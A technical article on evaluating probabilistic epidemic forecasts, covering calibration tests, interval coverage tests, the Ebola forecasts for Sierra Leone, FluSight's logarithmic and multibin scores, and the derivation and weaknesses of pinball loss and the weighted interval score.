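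Analysts who have the full distribution can make an exact correction. *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling Of Georeferenced Data* (2020) uses "fuzzy" intervals, in which an outcome at an end point counts as partly inside. For the Poisson 50% interval, a count of 0 would be 58.8% inside and a count of 1 would be 47.3% inside. Expected coverage is then 0.607 × 0.588 + 0.303 × 0.473 = 50%. Each fraction is the share of that outcome's jump in the cumulative distribution that lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so fuzzy coverage and the non-randomised PIT amount to the same calculation.

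### Testing calibration with scores

Forecasters have to judge a histogram by eye. Wei and Held (2014) developed a significance test for count forecasts, based on proper scoring rules. Each predictive distribution can be used to calculate the penalty expected under a scoring rule. If the forecasts are calibrated, the actual penalties should differ from the expected ones only by chance.

For forecast i, let sᵢ be the actual penalty, and let Eᵢ and Vᵢ be the mean and variance of the penalty when the outcome really comes from the forecast distribution. The test statistic is

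z = Σ (sᵢ − Eᵢ) / √(Σ Vᵢ)

For many independent, calibrated forecasts, z has approximately a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Meyer (2015), in *R/calibration.R*, implements this statistic and an alternative that standardizes each penalty before adding them up:

z* = Σ [(sᵢ − Eᵢ) / √Vᵢ] / √n

The software's manual, surveillance's *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, notes that statisticians have recommended z* for low counts. Users can choose among three penalties: the logarithmic score, the ranked probability score (the CRPS for counts) and the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which needs only the forecast's mean μ and variance σ²:

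DSS = (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ

The Dawid-Sebastiani version is easy to calculate by hand. The squared error (y − μ)² should average σ², so the expected score is 1 + 2 log σ. Subtracting it from the actual score gives s − E = (y − μ)²/σ² − 1. For the earlier forecast, with a mean of 100, k = 10 and a variance of 1,100, an outcome of 140 gives 1,600/1,100 − 1 = 0.45, a somewhat larger penalty than expected. A positive total means squared errors were larger than the forecasts implied, because the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. A negative total is a sign that the intervals were too wide.

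Suppose the true k is 5, so that the forecast's 95% interval covers only 85% of outcomes. The average of s − E is then 2,100/1,100 − 1 = 0.91, and √V is about 1.61. The typical z therefore grows as 0.91√n/1.61 and reaches 1.96 after about 12 independent forecasts. Even with 12 forecasts, the test would miss the error in k about half the time or more.

The Dawid-Sebastiani test can miss a bias in the mean when an error in the variance offsets it. If forecasts with a variance of 1,100 are always 20 too high and the true variance is 700, the average squared error is 700 + 20² = 1,100, exactly as expected. The test has no tendency to reject such forecasts however long the record, but a PIT histogram would show the slope. An example in the manual for the surveillance package illustrates a related weakness. It simulates six counts with means from 0.1 to 100 and k = 0.1, an extremely wide distribution.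 The test gives a p-value of 0.00004 for forecasts with the right means but k = 1. For forecasts with the right k but a mean of 1 for every count, the p-value is 0.70, or 0.13 with the ranked probability score. Six observations are enough here to detect the wrong spread, but not means that are off by a factor of up to 100.

For this reason, a high p-value is poor evidence of calibration. *Understanding norovirus reporting patterns in England* describes six models as "well-calibrated" because all their p-values, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 across two scores, were above 0.05. Those p-values mean only that the tests found no inconsistency.

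### Tests of interval coverage

Coverage needs no score and no full distribution, only a record of hits and misses. If 95% intervals are calibrated and the forecasts are independent, the number of misses in n weeks has a binomial distribution with a miss probability of 0.05. Take a model whose intervals contained the outcome in 17 of 20 independent weeks. One miss was expected and three occurred. The probability of three or more is

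1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ = 0.075

so coverage of 85% over 20 weeks is compatible with sound 95% intervals at the usual 5% threshold. Kupiec's test, which became standard for checking banks' loss forecasts in the 1990s, compares the likelihood of the record under the nominal miss rate with its likelihood under the observed rate:

LR = 2 log [(0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷) / (0.05³ × 0.95¹⁷)] = 2.81

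A chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom turns this into a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

The short record would also make real miscalibration hard to detect. With 20 weeks, the binomial test rejects at the 5% level only if there are at least four misses. If true coverage is 85%, the test rejects only 35% of the time. With 50 independent weeks, it needs six misses to reject, and it detects the same fault 78% of the time. Overly wide intervals are even harder to detect. Calibrated 95% intervals have no misses in 36% of 20-week records, so a record without misses doesn't show that the intervals are too wide.

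The number of misses also doesn't show their order. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature tested only the overall miss rate, even where the size of errors clearly changed over time. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) explains that his framework separates three hypotheses. Unconditional coverage means that misses occur at the nominal rate. Independence means that they don't cluster. Conditional coverage requires both, so past misses don't help to predict the next one.

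Christoffersen's test for clustering compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance of a miss after a hit. If five of 100 weekly forecasts miss, all in consecutive weeks, coverage is exactly 95%. But four of the five weeks after a miss are also misses (80%), compared with one of the 94 weeks after a hit (1%). The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 23.5, and the p-value is around one in a million. Epidemic forecasts are prone to clustered misses around turning points.

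However, the test looks back only one week. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) found it inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does over a trading day. Seasonal epidemics may cause the same problem over a year. Dumitrescu and colleagues instead split the record into blocks and test whether the number of misses per block follows a binomial distribution, which can reveal dependence over longer gaps.

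### When forecasts are not independent

All these p-values assume independent forecasts, but epidemic forecasts are dependent in at least three ways. Neighboring states share travelers, weather and variants, so they tend to have surprises together. A model's mistakes about the trend persist from week to week. Forecasts several weeks ahead also overlap in time. A forecast for week 10 made with data up to week 7 is affected by surprises in weeks 8, 9 and 10, and the next forecast, for week 11, by surprises in weeks 9, 10 and 11. Weeks 9 and 10 affect both forecasts, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect. Christoffersen's independence test is therefore fair for forecasts one step ahead, but it would wrongly reject ideal forecasts at longer horizons.

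Positive correlation makes ordinary p-values too small. If n forecasts each miss with probability α, and the average correlation between two misses is ρ, the variance of the number of misses is

n α (1 − α) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 95% intervals for six of 50 states miss in one week. If the states are independent, the p-value is 0.04. If the correlation ρ between misses in different states is 0.1, the variance of the number of misses is 5.9 times as large, and the 50 forecasts are about as informative as eight or nine independent ones. Six misses are then less than one standard deviation above the expected 2.5.

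Even small correlations between local forecast errors matter when many places are added together. In Huang's Japanese data, the average correlation between the standardized errors of two prefectures was 0.01 to 0.03. Over 47 prefectures, this made the variance of the national error 1.3 to 3.2 times what the model implied, even outside the holiday weeks that disrupt reporting.

Block resampling can correct the standard errors. An analyst cuts the record into blocks of, say, eight consecutive weeks, each containing all locations and horizons for those weeks. The analyst then draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the original, computes its coverage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much coverage could vary by chance, and it reflects correlations between neighboring states and nearby weeks because each block keeps them together.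 Huang used eight-week blocks for the syphilis forecasts from 2012 to 2024, about 32,000 of them, and showed that the one-point gap between 79.1% and 78.1% was larger than chance would explain.

Resampling cannot supply epidemics that the record lacks. A single year contains only six or seven eight-week blocks, and perhaps one of them includes the peak. Drawing that block repeatedly does not show how the model would perform at a different peak. Blocks must also be longer than the dependence they are meant to preserve, which leaves even fewer of them. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing two models' scores has no widely accepted extension to many locations, and that forecasts at several horizons raise similar difficulties.

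Analysts who monitor forecasts in real time raise the chance of a false alarm if they check an ordinary p-value every week. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) avoids this with e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid however often the analyst looks, but they have less power for forecasts several steps ahead. In the Swiss data, the e-value against calibration reached the order of 10,000 in one case at horizon 3, but the e-values no longer indicated miscalibration at horizons of 6 or more.

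### Calibration within phases of an epidemic

A flat PIT histogram is necessary for calibration in every phase of an epidemic, but it isn't sufficient. For example, forecasts might be too low while admissions rise, giving the PIT density 2u, and too high while admissions fall, giving it density 2(1 − u). If the phases last equally long, the average density is exactly 1 and the pooled histogram is flat. Central intervals don't reveal the fault either. During the rise, the 50% interval still contains 0.75² − 0.25² = 50% of outcomes, and the 90% interval contains 90%. But three quarters of outcomes exceed the forecast median, and nearly 10% exceed the 0.95 quantile instead of 5%. During this phase, a hospital that planned for that quantile would run short of beds nearly twice as often as it expected.

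Checking different periods separately can reveal differences in calibration. Huang's 95% intervals for the national syphilis count contained the outcome in 87% of ordinary weeks but only 41% of the 63 weeks with New Year, Golden Week or Obon holidays, when reporting fell in all prefectures at once. *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts* examined SARS-CoV-2 forecasts for England by period of the pandemic. For the best model, fewer than 75% of infection estimates fell within the 90% interval one week ahead, but more than 80% did so at every horizon during the period covering Christmas and the third lockdown.

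We have to define phases by what forecasters knew at the time, such as a holiday, a lockdown or last week's growth rate. If we select the weeks in which admissions turned out to be unusually high, even an ideal forecast will seem too low, because we have chosen the weeks in which it missed. Dividing the data into phases also shortens each record, and the 20-week example shows how quickly a test loses power with shorter records.

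### Ebola forecasts in Sierra Leone

From November 28, 2014, a group based mainly at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published weekly forecasts of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) tested the group's own forecasts for Western Area, Sierra Leone, where they had informed hospital bed planning.

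The underlying SEIR model had a transmission rate that could drift from day to day and an approximately negative binomial distribution for reported cases. Each week, the group fitted it to the data then available. For the evaluation, the researchers extended these fits forward in 16 ways. They included or removed random noise in transmission and reporting, let the transmission rate keep drifting or held it fixed, and started from the last data point or the one before. The epidemic lasted 27 weeks, which left 24 forecasts one week ahead and 21 four weeks ahead.

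Funk and colleagues computed randomised PITs and applied the Anderson-Darling test, which measures how far a set of values departs from a uniform distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. To limit the effect of randomisation, they averaged the p-value over ten draws. They took a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, and 0.01 or less as good evidence. They also measured bias as

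B = 1 − [F(y) + F(y − 1)]

which runs from −1, when the whole forecast lies below the outcome, to 1, when it lies entirely above.

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, best-calibrated variant | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| p-value, variant published during the epidemic | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Bias, best-calibrated variant | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

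The best variant passed the test up to two weeks ahead but did worse at longer horizons. The number of forecasts hardly changed with the horizon, so larger samples can't explain the falling p-values. Overlap between forecasts may explain part of the fall, since the Anderson-Darling test assumes independence. But the bias also grew steadily with the horizon. A bias of 0.40 means that, on average, the outcome fell at about the 30th percentile of its forecast. The researchers point to the model's assumption that transmission would not decline further, when in fact it declined through most of the epidemic, probably because of more isolation beds and changes in behavior.

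The published variant did worse than the best one even one week ahead. It included random noise in transmission and reporting, which the best variant did not. If the intervals were too narrow, one would expect that noise to help. Perhaps uncertainty about the transmission rate had already made the intervals wide enough, though the p-values alone can't show this. Choosing the best of 16 variants in hindsight exaggerates how well it performs, but the ranking had changed little since early in the epidemic. Funk and colleagues conclude that tracking calibration at the time would have led them to publish a better variant.

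They recommend treating calibration as a precondition and using scores only to choose among the models that pass. Their own results show how much this rule can depend on the p-value threshold. Two weeks ahead, a simple autoregressive model, which extrapolates from recent counts without modeling transmission, had a p-value of 0.03 against 0.14 for the best epidemic model, so the rule favors the epidemic model. But the autoregressive forecasts were about twice as sharp, and their mean ranked probability score was better, at 43 against 50. The p-values come from 23 overlapping forecasts of one epidemic, so the difference between them is weak grounds for discarding the model with the better score.

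## From binned forecasts to quantiles: pinball loss and the weighted interval score, 2013 to 2021

Funk and colleagues could apply any score to the Ebola forecasts because they had the full predictive distribution from every variant. A forecast hub has only the numbers that teams submit, so the submission format limits which scores it can use. FluSight used different formats before and after the COVID-19 pandemic. In their review of ten seasons, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic score up to 2019/20 and a version of the weighted interval score from 2021/22.

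### Probabilities for bins

In the first challenge, the "Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge", each team had to submit nine forecasts, one every two weeks, of the start, peak, length and intensity of the national flu season. Teams also had to use a digital source, such as Twitter or internet searches (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016). CDC judged that round qualitatively and began scoring probabilities the following season (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*).

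Forecasts in this period were for influenza-like illness, or ILI, rather than hospital admissions. A patient has ILI if they have a temperature of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat, and no known cause other than flu. Each week, a network of outpatient clinics reported what percentage of visits were for ILI, and CDC weighted the results by state population. Teams forecast this percentage one to four weeks ahead, along with the week the season would start, the week it would peak and the height of the peak. "One week ahead" meant one week after the latest published data, and because of reporting delays, that was the week that had just ended.

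*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (Osthus, 2022) describes the bins. Percentages were split into 131 bins, of which 130 were 0.1 percentage points wide and covered 0 to 13%, and the last held everything above. For the timing of the season, each week was a bin. Teams gave every bin a probability, and the probabilities for each target had to sum to 1.

The logarithmic score uses only one of these numbers. If the outcome fell in bin i, and the forecast gave that bin the probability pᵢ, then

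S = ln pᵢ

as CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an early set of rules, defines it. Larger values are better, and the maximum is 0. A probability of 0.2 scores −1.61 and a probability of 0.4 scores −0.92. The exponential of a model's average score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened, a figure that FluSight calls skill. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* also interprets the score in terms of betting. If one model sets the prices of bets on the bins and another model places the bets, the difference between their average scores is an estimate of how fast the second model's money grows.

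The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities p and reports q. Since ln x is at most x − 1, and equal to it only at x = 1, the expected gain from misreporting is

Σ pₜ ln(qₜ/pₜ) ≤ Σ pₜ (qₜ/pₜ − 1) = Σ qₜ − Σ pₜ = 0

A forecast that gave the outcome no probability would score minus infinity, and one such week would make a team's average minus infinity too. CDC therefore replaced these scores with −10, and gave the same score to missing forecasts. Bracher and colleagues point out that this floor makes the score improper, though the incentive to misreport probabilities is tiny. Moving a small probability p from one bin to the others adds about p to the expected score and subtracts p(ln p + 10), so it raises the score only if p is below e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100.

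### Credit for nearby bins

A larger problem came from a change that CDC made before the 2015–16 season. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that the score for that season added up the probabilities of the observed bin and its two neighbors before taking the logarithm. In CDC's example, a forecast gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If it starts in week 45, the forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, where the ordinary logarithmic score would be ln 0.3 = −1.20. The general form is the multibin logarithmic score:

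MBlogS = ln(p_{y−d} + … + p_{y+d})

By 2018–19, d was one week for timing and five bins for percentages, so a percentage forecast got full credit for any probability it placed within half a percentage point of the outcome.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, proved that this score rewards misreporting. Take any forecast and blur it by replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbors on either side. The sum inside the multibin score is 2d + 1 times the blurred probability of the observed bin, so

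MBlogS(forecast) = ln(blurred probability of the outcome) + ln(2d + 1)

The second term is a constant, so the multibin score is the ordinary logarithmic score applied to the blurred forecast. Since the ordinary score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred version of their report matches their beliefs as closely as possible. Blurring spreads probability out, so the report has to be sharper than their beliefs.

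Suppose a forecaster thinks the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. Reporting those probabilities honestly gives an expected score of ⅓ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln 1 + ⅓ ln ⅔ = −0.27. Claiming to be certain of week 4 gets a perfect score of 0 in all three cases, although the claim is wrong two times in three. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes week 4 has a probability of 1/3 and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a probability of 1/6 each. The report with the best expected score gives 50% each to weeks 3 and 5 and nothing to week 4, the week the forecaster considers most likely. It scores −0.46 on average, compared with −0.64 for the honest report.

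Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts that the Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. He treated each forecast as the team's honest belief and computed the report that would maximize its expected score. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For forecasts one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, so the typical credited probability rose from 74% to 83%. But the altered distributions consisted of spikes with gaps between them, and would have been useless to a health department.

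Bracher strongly doubted that any team had done this deliberately. But forecasters often choose the model settings that score best on past seasons, and if the score is improper, this can make a model overconfident without anyone intending it.

Reich, Osthus and colleagues, a group that included CDC staff, replied with a letter about what makes a score useful and interpretable in public health. Both sides agreed that the score was improper, which Reich and others had acknowledged before Bracher's letter. They had defended it as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance", and other FluSight researchers had argued that later revisions to the data hardly affect it. The first argument has some force, because an official who would make the same plans for 3.1% and 3.4% has little reason to care which a forecast favored. But CDC could publish such a measure for officials and still rank the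 models by a proper score, as Bracher recommended.

From the 2019–20 season onward, CDC scored forecasts only on the probability they gave the observed bin. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) attribute the change to this exchange in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*. Osthus compared his model Inferno with the 2018–19 entrants and found that it would have placed second of 34 in the national and regional challenge under the earlier multibin score, but fourth under the single-bin score. The actual winner, Dante, came first under both.

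### Why COVID-19 counts did not fit into bins

The single-bin rule had been in use for one season when COVID-19 arrived. One set of bins had worked for ILI because it is a percentage, and because two decades of data showed how high it could go. Weekly COVID-19 deaths had no common scale across locations. If a hub had used 130 bins, each ten deaths wide, plus one for everything above, a small state with fewer than ten deaths a week would always have been in the first bin and a national count of 10,000 in the last. Each location could have had its own bins, but someone would have had to choose them, change them as the epidemic grew, and get dozens of teams to adopt every change. Bracher and colleagues doubted that this was feasible in an acute outbreak.

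In a quantile forecast, teams report the value at each of a fixed set of probability levels, rather than a probability for each bin of values the organizers set. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub could therefore use the same 23 levels for Wyoming and for the whole country.

Quantiles do not contain enough information to compute the logarithmic score, which requires the probability of the exact outcome. An analyst could interpolate between two quantiles, but beyond the outermost ones the probability depends on the shape of the tail, which the team never submitted. Even perfectly calibrated 98% intervals miss 2% of outcomes, or about one state in 50 every week. Those outcomes usually have the greatest influence on an average logarithmic score, and the analyst would have to guess their probabilities.

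### Pinball loss

A quantile forecast needs a penalty that is lowest, on average, at the right quantile. Let q be the forecast for the quantile at level τ, and y the outcome. The pinball loss is

L(q, y) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

For the median, τ is 0.5 and the loss is half the absolute error. For the 0.975 quantile, each admission by which the observed count exceeds the forecast adds 0.975 to the loss, and each admission by which it falls short adds 0.025, a ratio of 39 to 1. This favors a high forecast, and calculus shows that the expected loss is lowest at the 0.975 quantile of the forecaster's distribution.

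Suppose the outcome has density f and distribution function F. The expected loss is

E(q) = τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<q} (q − y) f(y) dy

Raising q by a small amount brings it closer to all outcomes above it, which have probability 1 − F(q), and moves it away from all outcomes below it, which have probability F(q). The derivative is therefore

E′(q) = −τ [1 − F(q)] + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ

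This is zero when F(q) = τ, which defines the τ quantile. The second derivative, f(q), is never negative, so the expected loss is at its minimum there.

Counts have no density, but the argument is almost the same. Raising q from one whole number to the next changes the expected loss by exactly F(q) − τ. The expected loss therefore falls as long as F(q) is below τ, and stops falling at the first whole number where F(q) is at least τ. The hubs define the quantile as that number.

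The sum of pinball losses over several levels is also a proper score, because each quantile has its own penalty and the forecaster minimizes the total by getting each one right. The total is strictly proper only for the quantiles the hub asks for. Two predictive distributions with the same 23 quantiles get the same score, even if one extends to catastrophic values beyond the 0.99 quantile and the other doesn't. Modelers also use pinball loss to train models to forecast a particular quantile directly.

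The weighted interval score, or WIS, is twice the average pinball loss over the submitted quantiles. With K central intervals and a median, there are 2K + 1 quantiles, and

WIS = [2 / (2K + 1)] × Σ L(q_τ, y)

A lower WIS is better. The factor of 2 puts the score on the scale of the absolute error. If all of a team's quantiles are the same number, the WIS is the distance from that number to the outcome.

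For the invented forecast with a median of 100 and an outcome of 140, the five losses are:

| Quantile level | Forecast | Calculation | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 60 | 0.025 × 80 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 0.25 × 55 | 13.75 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 40 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 118 | 0.75 × 22 | 16.5 |
| 0.975 | 170 | 0.025 × 30 | 0.75 |

They add up to 53, so the WIS is 2 × 53 / 5 = 21.2 admissions. A forecast of 100 without intervals would have scored 40, which is much worse. If the outcome had been exactly 100, including the intervals would have worsened the score only slightly, from 0 to 4.4.

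### The same score from intervals

The name of the WIS comes from a different way of writing it. For a central interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, the interval score is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l

IS_α = (u − l) if y is inside the interval

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty proportional to how far the observed count falls outside it. The penalty is larger for intervals with higher nominal coverage. Each admission outside a 95% interval (α = 0.05) adds 40 to the score, while each admission outside a 50% interval (α = 0.5) adds 4.

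The WIS combines K of these scores with the absolute error of the median, m:

WIS = [1 / (K + ½)] × [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) IS_αₖ]

The two formulas agree. If the outcome is inside an interval, the pinball losses at its two ends are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). If the outcome is above the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Both sums equal α/2 times the interval score, and the case below the interval is symmetric. The median term, ½|y − m|, is the median's pinball loss. The second bracket is therefore the sum of all 2K + 1 pinball losses, and dividing by K + ½ equals multiplying by 2/(2K + 1).

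In the example, the median contributes ½ × 40 = 20. The 50% interval is 33 wide and misses the outcome by 22, so its interval score is 33 + 4 × 22 = 121, and it contributes 0.25 × 121 = 30.25. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 110, and it contributes 0.025 × 110 = 2.75. The total is 53, and 53 / 2.5 = 21.2, as before.

An early preprint by Bracher and colleagues gave the median twice this weight and divided by K + 1. Under that definition, the example's score would be 24.3. The definition also broke the equivalence with pinball loss, so they revised it. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

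The ideas behind the WIS predate 2020. Bracher and colleagues trace them to statistical papers from 1968 and 1972, and an energy forecasting competition in 2014 ranked its entrants by average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles, which equals half the WIS.

### The limit with many quantiles

As a hub adds more evenly spaced levels, the average in the WIS turns into an integral, and the score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The usual definition of the CRPS compares the whole predictive distribution function F with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

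CRPS = ∫_{x<y} F(x)² dx + ∫_{x≥y} [1 − F(x)]² dx

The connection to quantiles comes from writing the square as an integral over levels. F(x)² is twice the integral of τ from 0 to F(x), and those are the levels whose quantiles are at or below x. A quantile q_τ below the outcome is counted at every x from q_τ up to y, so the first term becomes the integral of 2τ(y − q_τ) over all quantiles below y. In the same way, the second term becomes the integral of 2(1 − τ)(q_τ − y) over all quantiles above y. Together,

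CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ L(q_τ, y) dτ

The hub's 23 levels are evenly spaced except for extra ones at 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99, which give the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does. The difference is small in practice. When Bracher and colleagues converted the forecasts of 26 models from the 2016/17 FluSight season into quantiles, each model's average WIS was almost the same as its average CRPS.

Both scores are in the units of the forecast, so an average over many locations depends mostly on large states and weeks with high counts. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Hubs also report relative WIS, which compares models on the forecasts they have in common. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for transforming the counts before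 scoring them.

### Spread, overprediction and underprediction

The interval formula divides the WIS into three parts. Spread is the weighted width of all the intervals. Underprediction is the penalty for outcomes above the median and the intervals, and overprediction is the penalty for outcomes below them. The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each admission by which the outcome misses an interval adds the same amount to the WIS, whatever the interval's level.

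In the example, spread is (0.25 × 33 + 0.025 × 110) / 2.5 = 4.4. Underprediction is (½ × 40 + 22) / 2.5 = 16.8 and overprediction is zero, so most of the score comes from forecasting too low. Narrower intervals around the same median could have reduced spread by at most 4.4 points, and they would have increased the underprediction penalty.

Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare KCDE and SARIMA, the two models whose PIT histograms both had humps. One week ahead, KCDE's average WIS was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35. Their intervals had similar widths, so nearly all of the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for misses. The coverage of KCDE's 80% intervals was further from 80% than SARIMA's, but KCDE still scored better because its forecasts were closer to the truth.

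The spread term measures sharpness. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has penalties for over- and underprediction, so they don't measure miscalibration, though people often read them that way. If outcomes follow the normal distribution that a forecaster reports, spread makes up 41% of the expected CRPS, and the penalties make up the other 59%, split equally between over- and underprediction. A penalty that is consistently much larger than the other suggests bias, but their total doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow.

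### A surprising outcome under two scores

The WIS and the logarithmic score can rank two forecasts differently, especially when both were far off. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, F and G, when the outcome is 190. F has a mean of 60 and k = 4, which gives a standard deviation of 31. G has a mean of 80 and k = 10, which gives a standard deviation of 27.

| | F | G | Better forecast |
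|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 | F |
| WIS (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 | G |

The WIS values come from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*, because the original article printed slightly lower ones. F has the better logarithmic score because its wider distribution gave a count of exactly 190 about 38% more probability than G did, although both probabilities were below 1 in 10,000. G has the better WIS because its quantiles were nearer to 190. The logarithmic score ignores how close the rest of the distribution was to 190, so a forecast that put nearly all its probability on 189 would get no credit for being close.

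The preferable behavior depends on how the forecast is used. A hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G, so it would have been slightly less short of beds under G. A scientist who wants to know which model describes the epidemic better has more reason to prefer the logarithmic score, because it uses the probability each model assigned to the data. Bracher and colleagues concede that the logarithmic score may also be the better choice where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

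The same conflict appeared in the real FluSight forecasts. Two of the 26 models from 2016/17, both from the FluOutlook team, had fairly accurate centers but much too thin tails. They did comparatively well on the WIS, the CRPS and the absolute error, but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. The same three models came out best on every score. The WIS also agreed very closely with the old multibin score, so it offers much of the tolerance for near misses that FluSight's organizers had wanted, without the multibin score's incentive to misreport.

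### How little the outer quantiles count

The FluOutlook models point to a weakness of the WIS for anyone who relies on 95% intervals. With 23 quantiles, placing the 0.975 quantile 100 admissions too high adds 2/23 × 0.025 × 100 = 0.22 to the score in an ordinary week. Placing it 100 admissions too low adds up to 8.5 points when the outcome exceeds it, but that happens rarely, so the average penalty is also small.

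Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and a team gets every quantile right from 0.1 to 0.9, but repeats its 0.1 quantile at all lower levels and its 0.9 quantile at all higher ones. Its 90%, 95% and 98% intervals are then identical to its 80% interval, so the 98% interval misses 20% of outcomes, ten times as many as it should. Averaged over the 23 levels, the expected pinball loss, and therefore the WIS, rises by only 2.2%. Centering an otherwise correct forecast a fifth of a standard deviation too high would raise the WIS by about the same amount, but its 95% interval would still contain 94.5% of outcomes.

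Intervals that are too narrow or too wide at every level are also cheap. Let the true standard deviation be σ and the reported one cσ, with the mean correct. The expected CRPS is then

σ × [√(2(1 + c²)/π) − c/√π]

The table compares the resulting increase with the effect on the logarithmic score. The last column shows the fall in the typical (geometric mean) probability that the forecast assigns to outcomes.

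| Reported width / correct width | Actual coverage of 95% intervals | Increase in CRPS | Fall in typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 16% | 27% |

A model whose intervals are 30% too narrow has an expected CRPS about 3% above the ideal. A calibrated model whose typical errors are 5% larger has a CRPS 5% above the ideal, so the overconfident model ranks higher even though its 95% intervals miss 17% of outcomes. The score is still proper, because widening the intervals would improve the overconfident model's expected score. But the improvement is so small that a team can easily overlook it or fail to distinguish it from noise in a single season. Ranking first on WIS is therefore weak evidence that a model's 95% intervals contain 95%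 of outcomes.

A hub could choose different weights, because the WIS stays proper with any non-negative weights on the intervals. Bracher and colleagues say that other choices may suit other purposes. For the team that repeated its 80% interval, the ordinary interval score at the 95% level would have risen by 36%. But such a change in weights would make rankings noisier, because a few extreme weeks would then decide them.

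### Cooke's objections

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies how to assess expert judgment, objected to the interval score in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (March 2022). He welcomed the use of performance data but argued that the score trades overconfidence against sharpness in ways many people would find odd. His examples use an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

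The interval score is meant for central intervals, which at the 90% level leave out 5% of outcomes at each end. The interval from 0.05 to 0.95 does this and has an expected score of 0.95. The interval from 0.1 to 1 has the same width and also contains 90% of outcomes, but its expected score is 1, which is worse. Cooke sees no reason to prefer the first, but a forecaster who reports 0.1 to 1 has given the wrong values for both the 5% and 95% quantiles. That matters to a hospital, which needs to know how often admissions will exceed the upper end. Bracher and colleagues restricted the score to central intervals so that each one corresponds to two definite quantiles, and they acknowledge that scoring other kinds of interval is harder.

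Cooke also showed that experts could improve their score by choosing a different level. The central 80% interval has an expected score of 0.9 and the central 2% interval has one of 0.51, although both are equally honest reports. This would be a serious flaw if forecasters could choose their levels, but the hubs require every team to submit the same 23 quantiles.

Cooke's most striking example is an interval of zero length at 0.5. An expert who claims that it has a 40% chance of containing the outcome gets an expected score of 0.83, better than the 0.95 for the correct 90% interval, even though it will practically never contain the outcome. But this again compares two different levels. The correct 40% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the false claim does worsen the expert's score. Cooke's objection still applies to the size of the penalty, since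 the score is only 19% worse when the claimed coverage is 40% and the real coverage is zero. The interval score penalizes this much more heavily at the 90% level, where Cooke calculates that the same zero-length interval would score 5.

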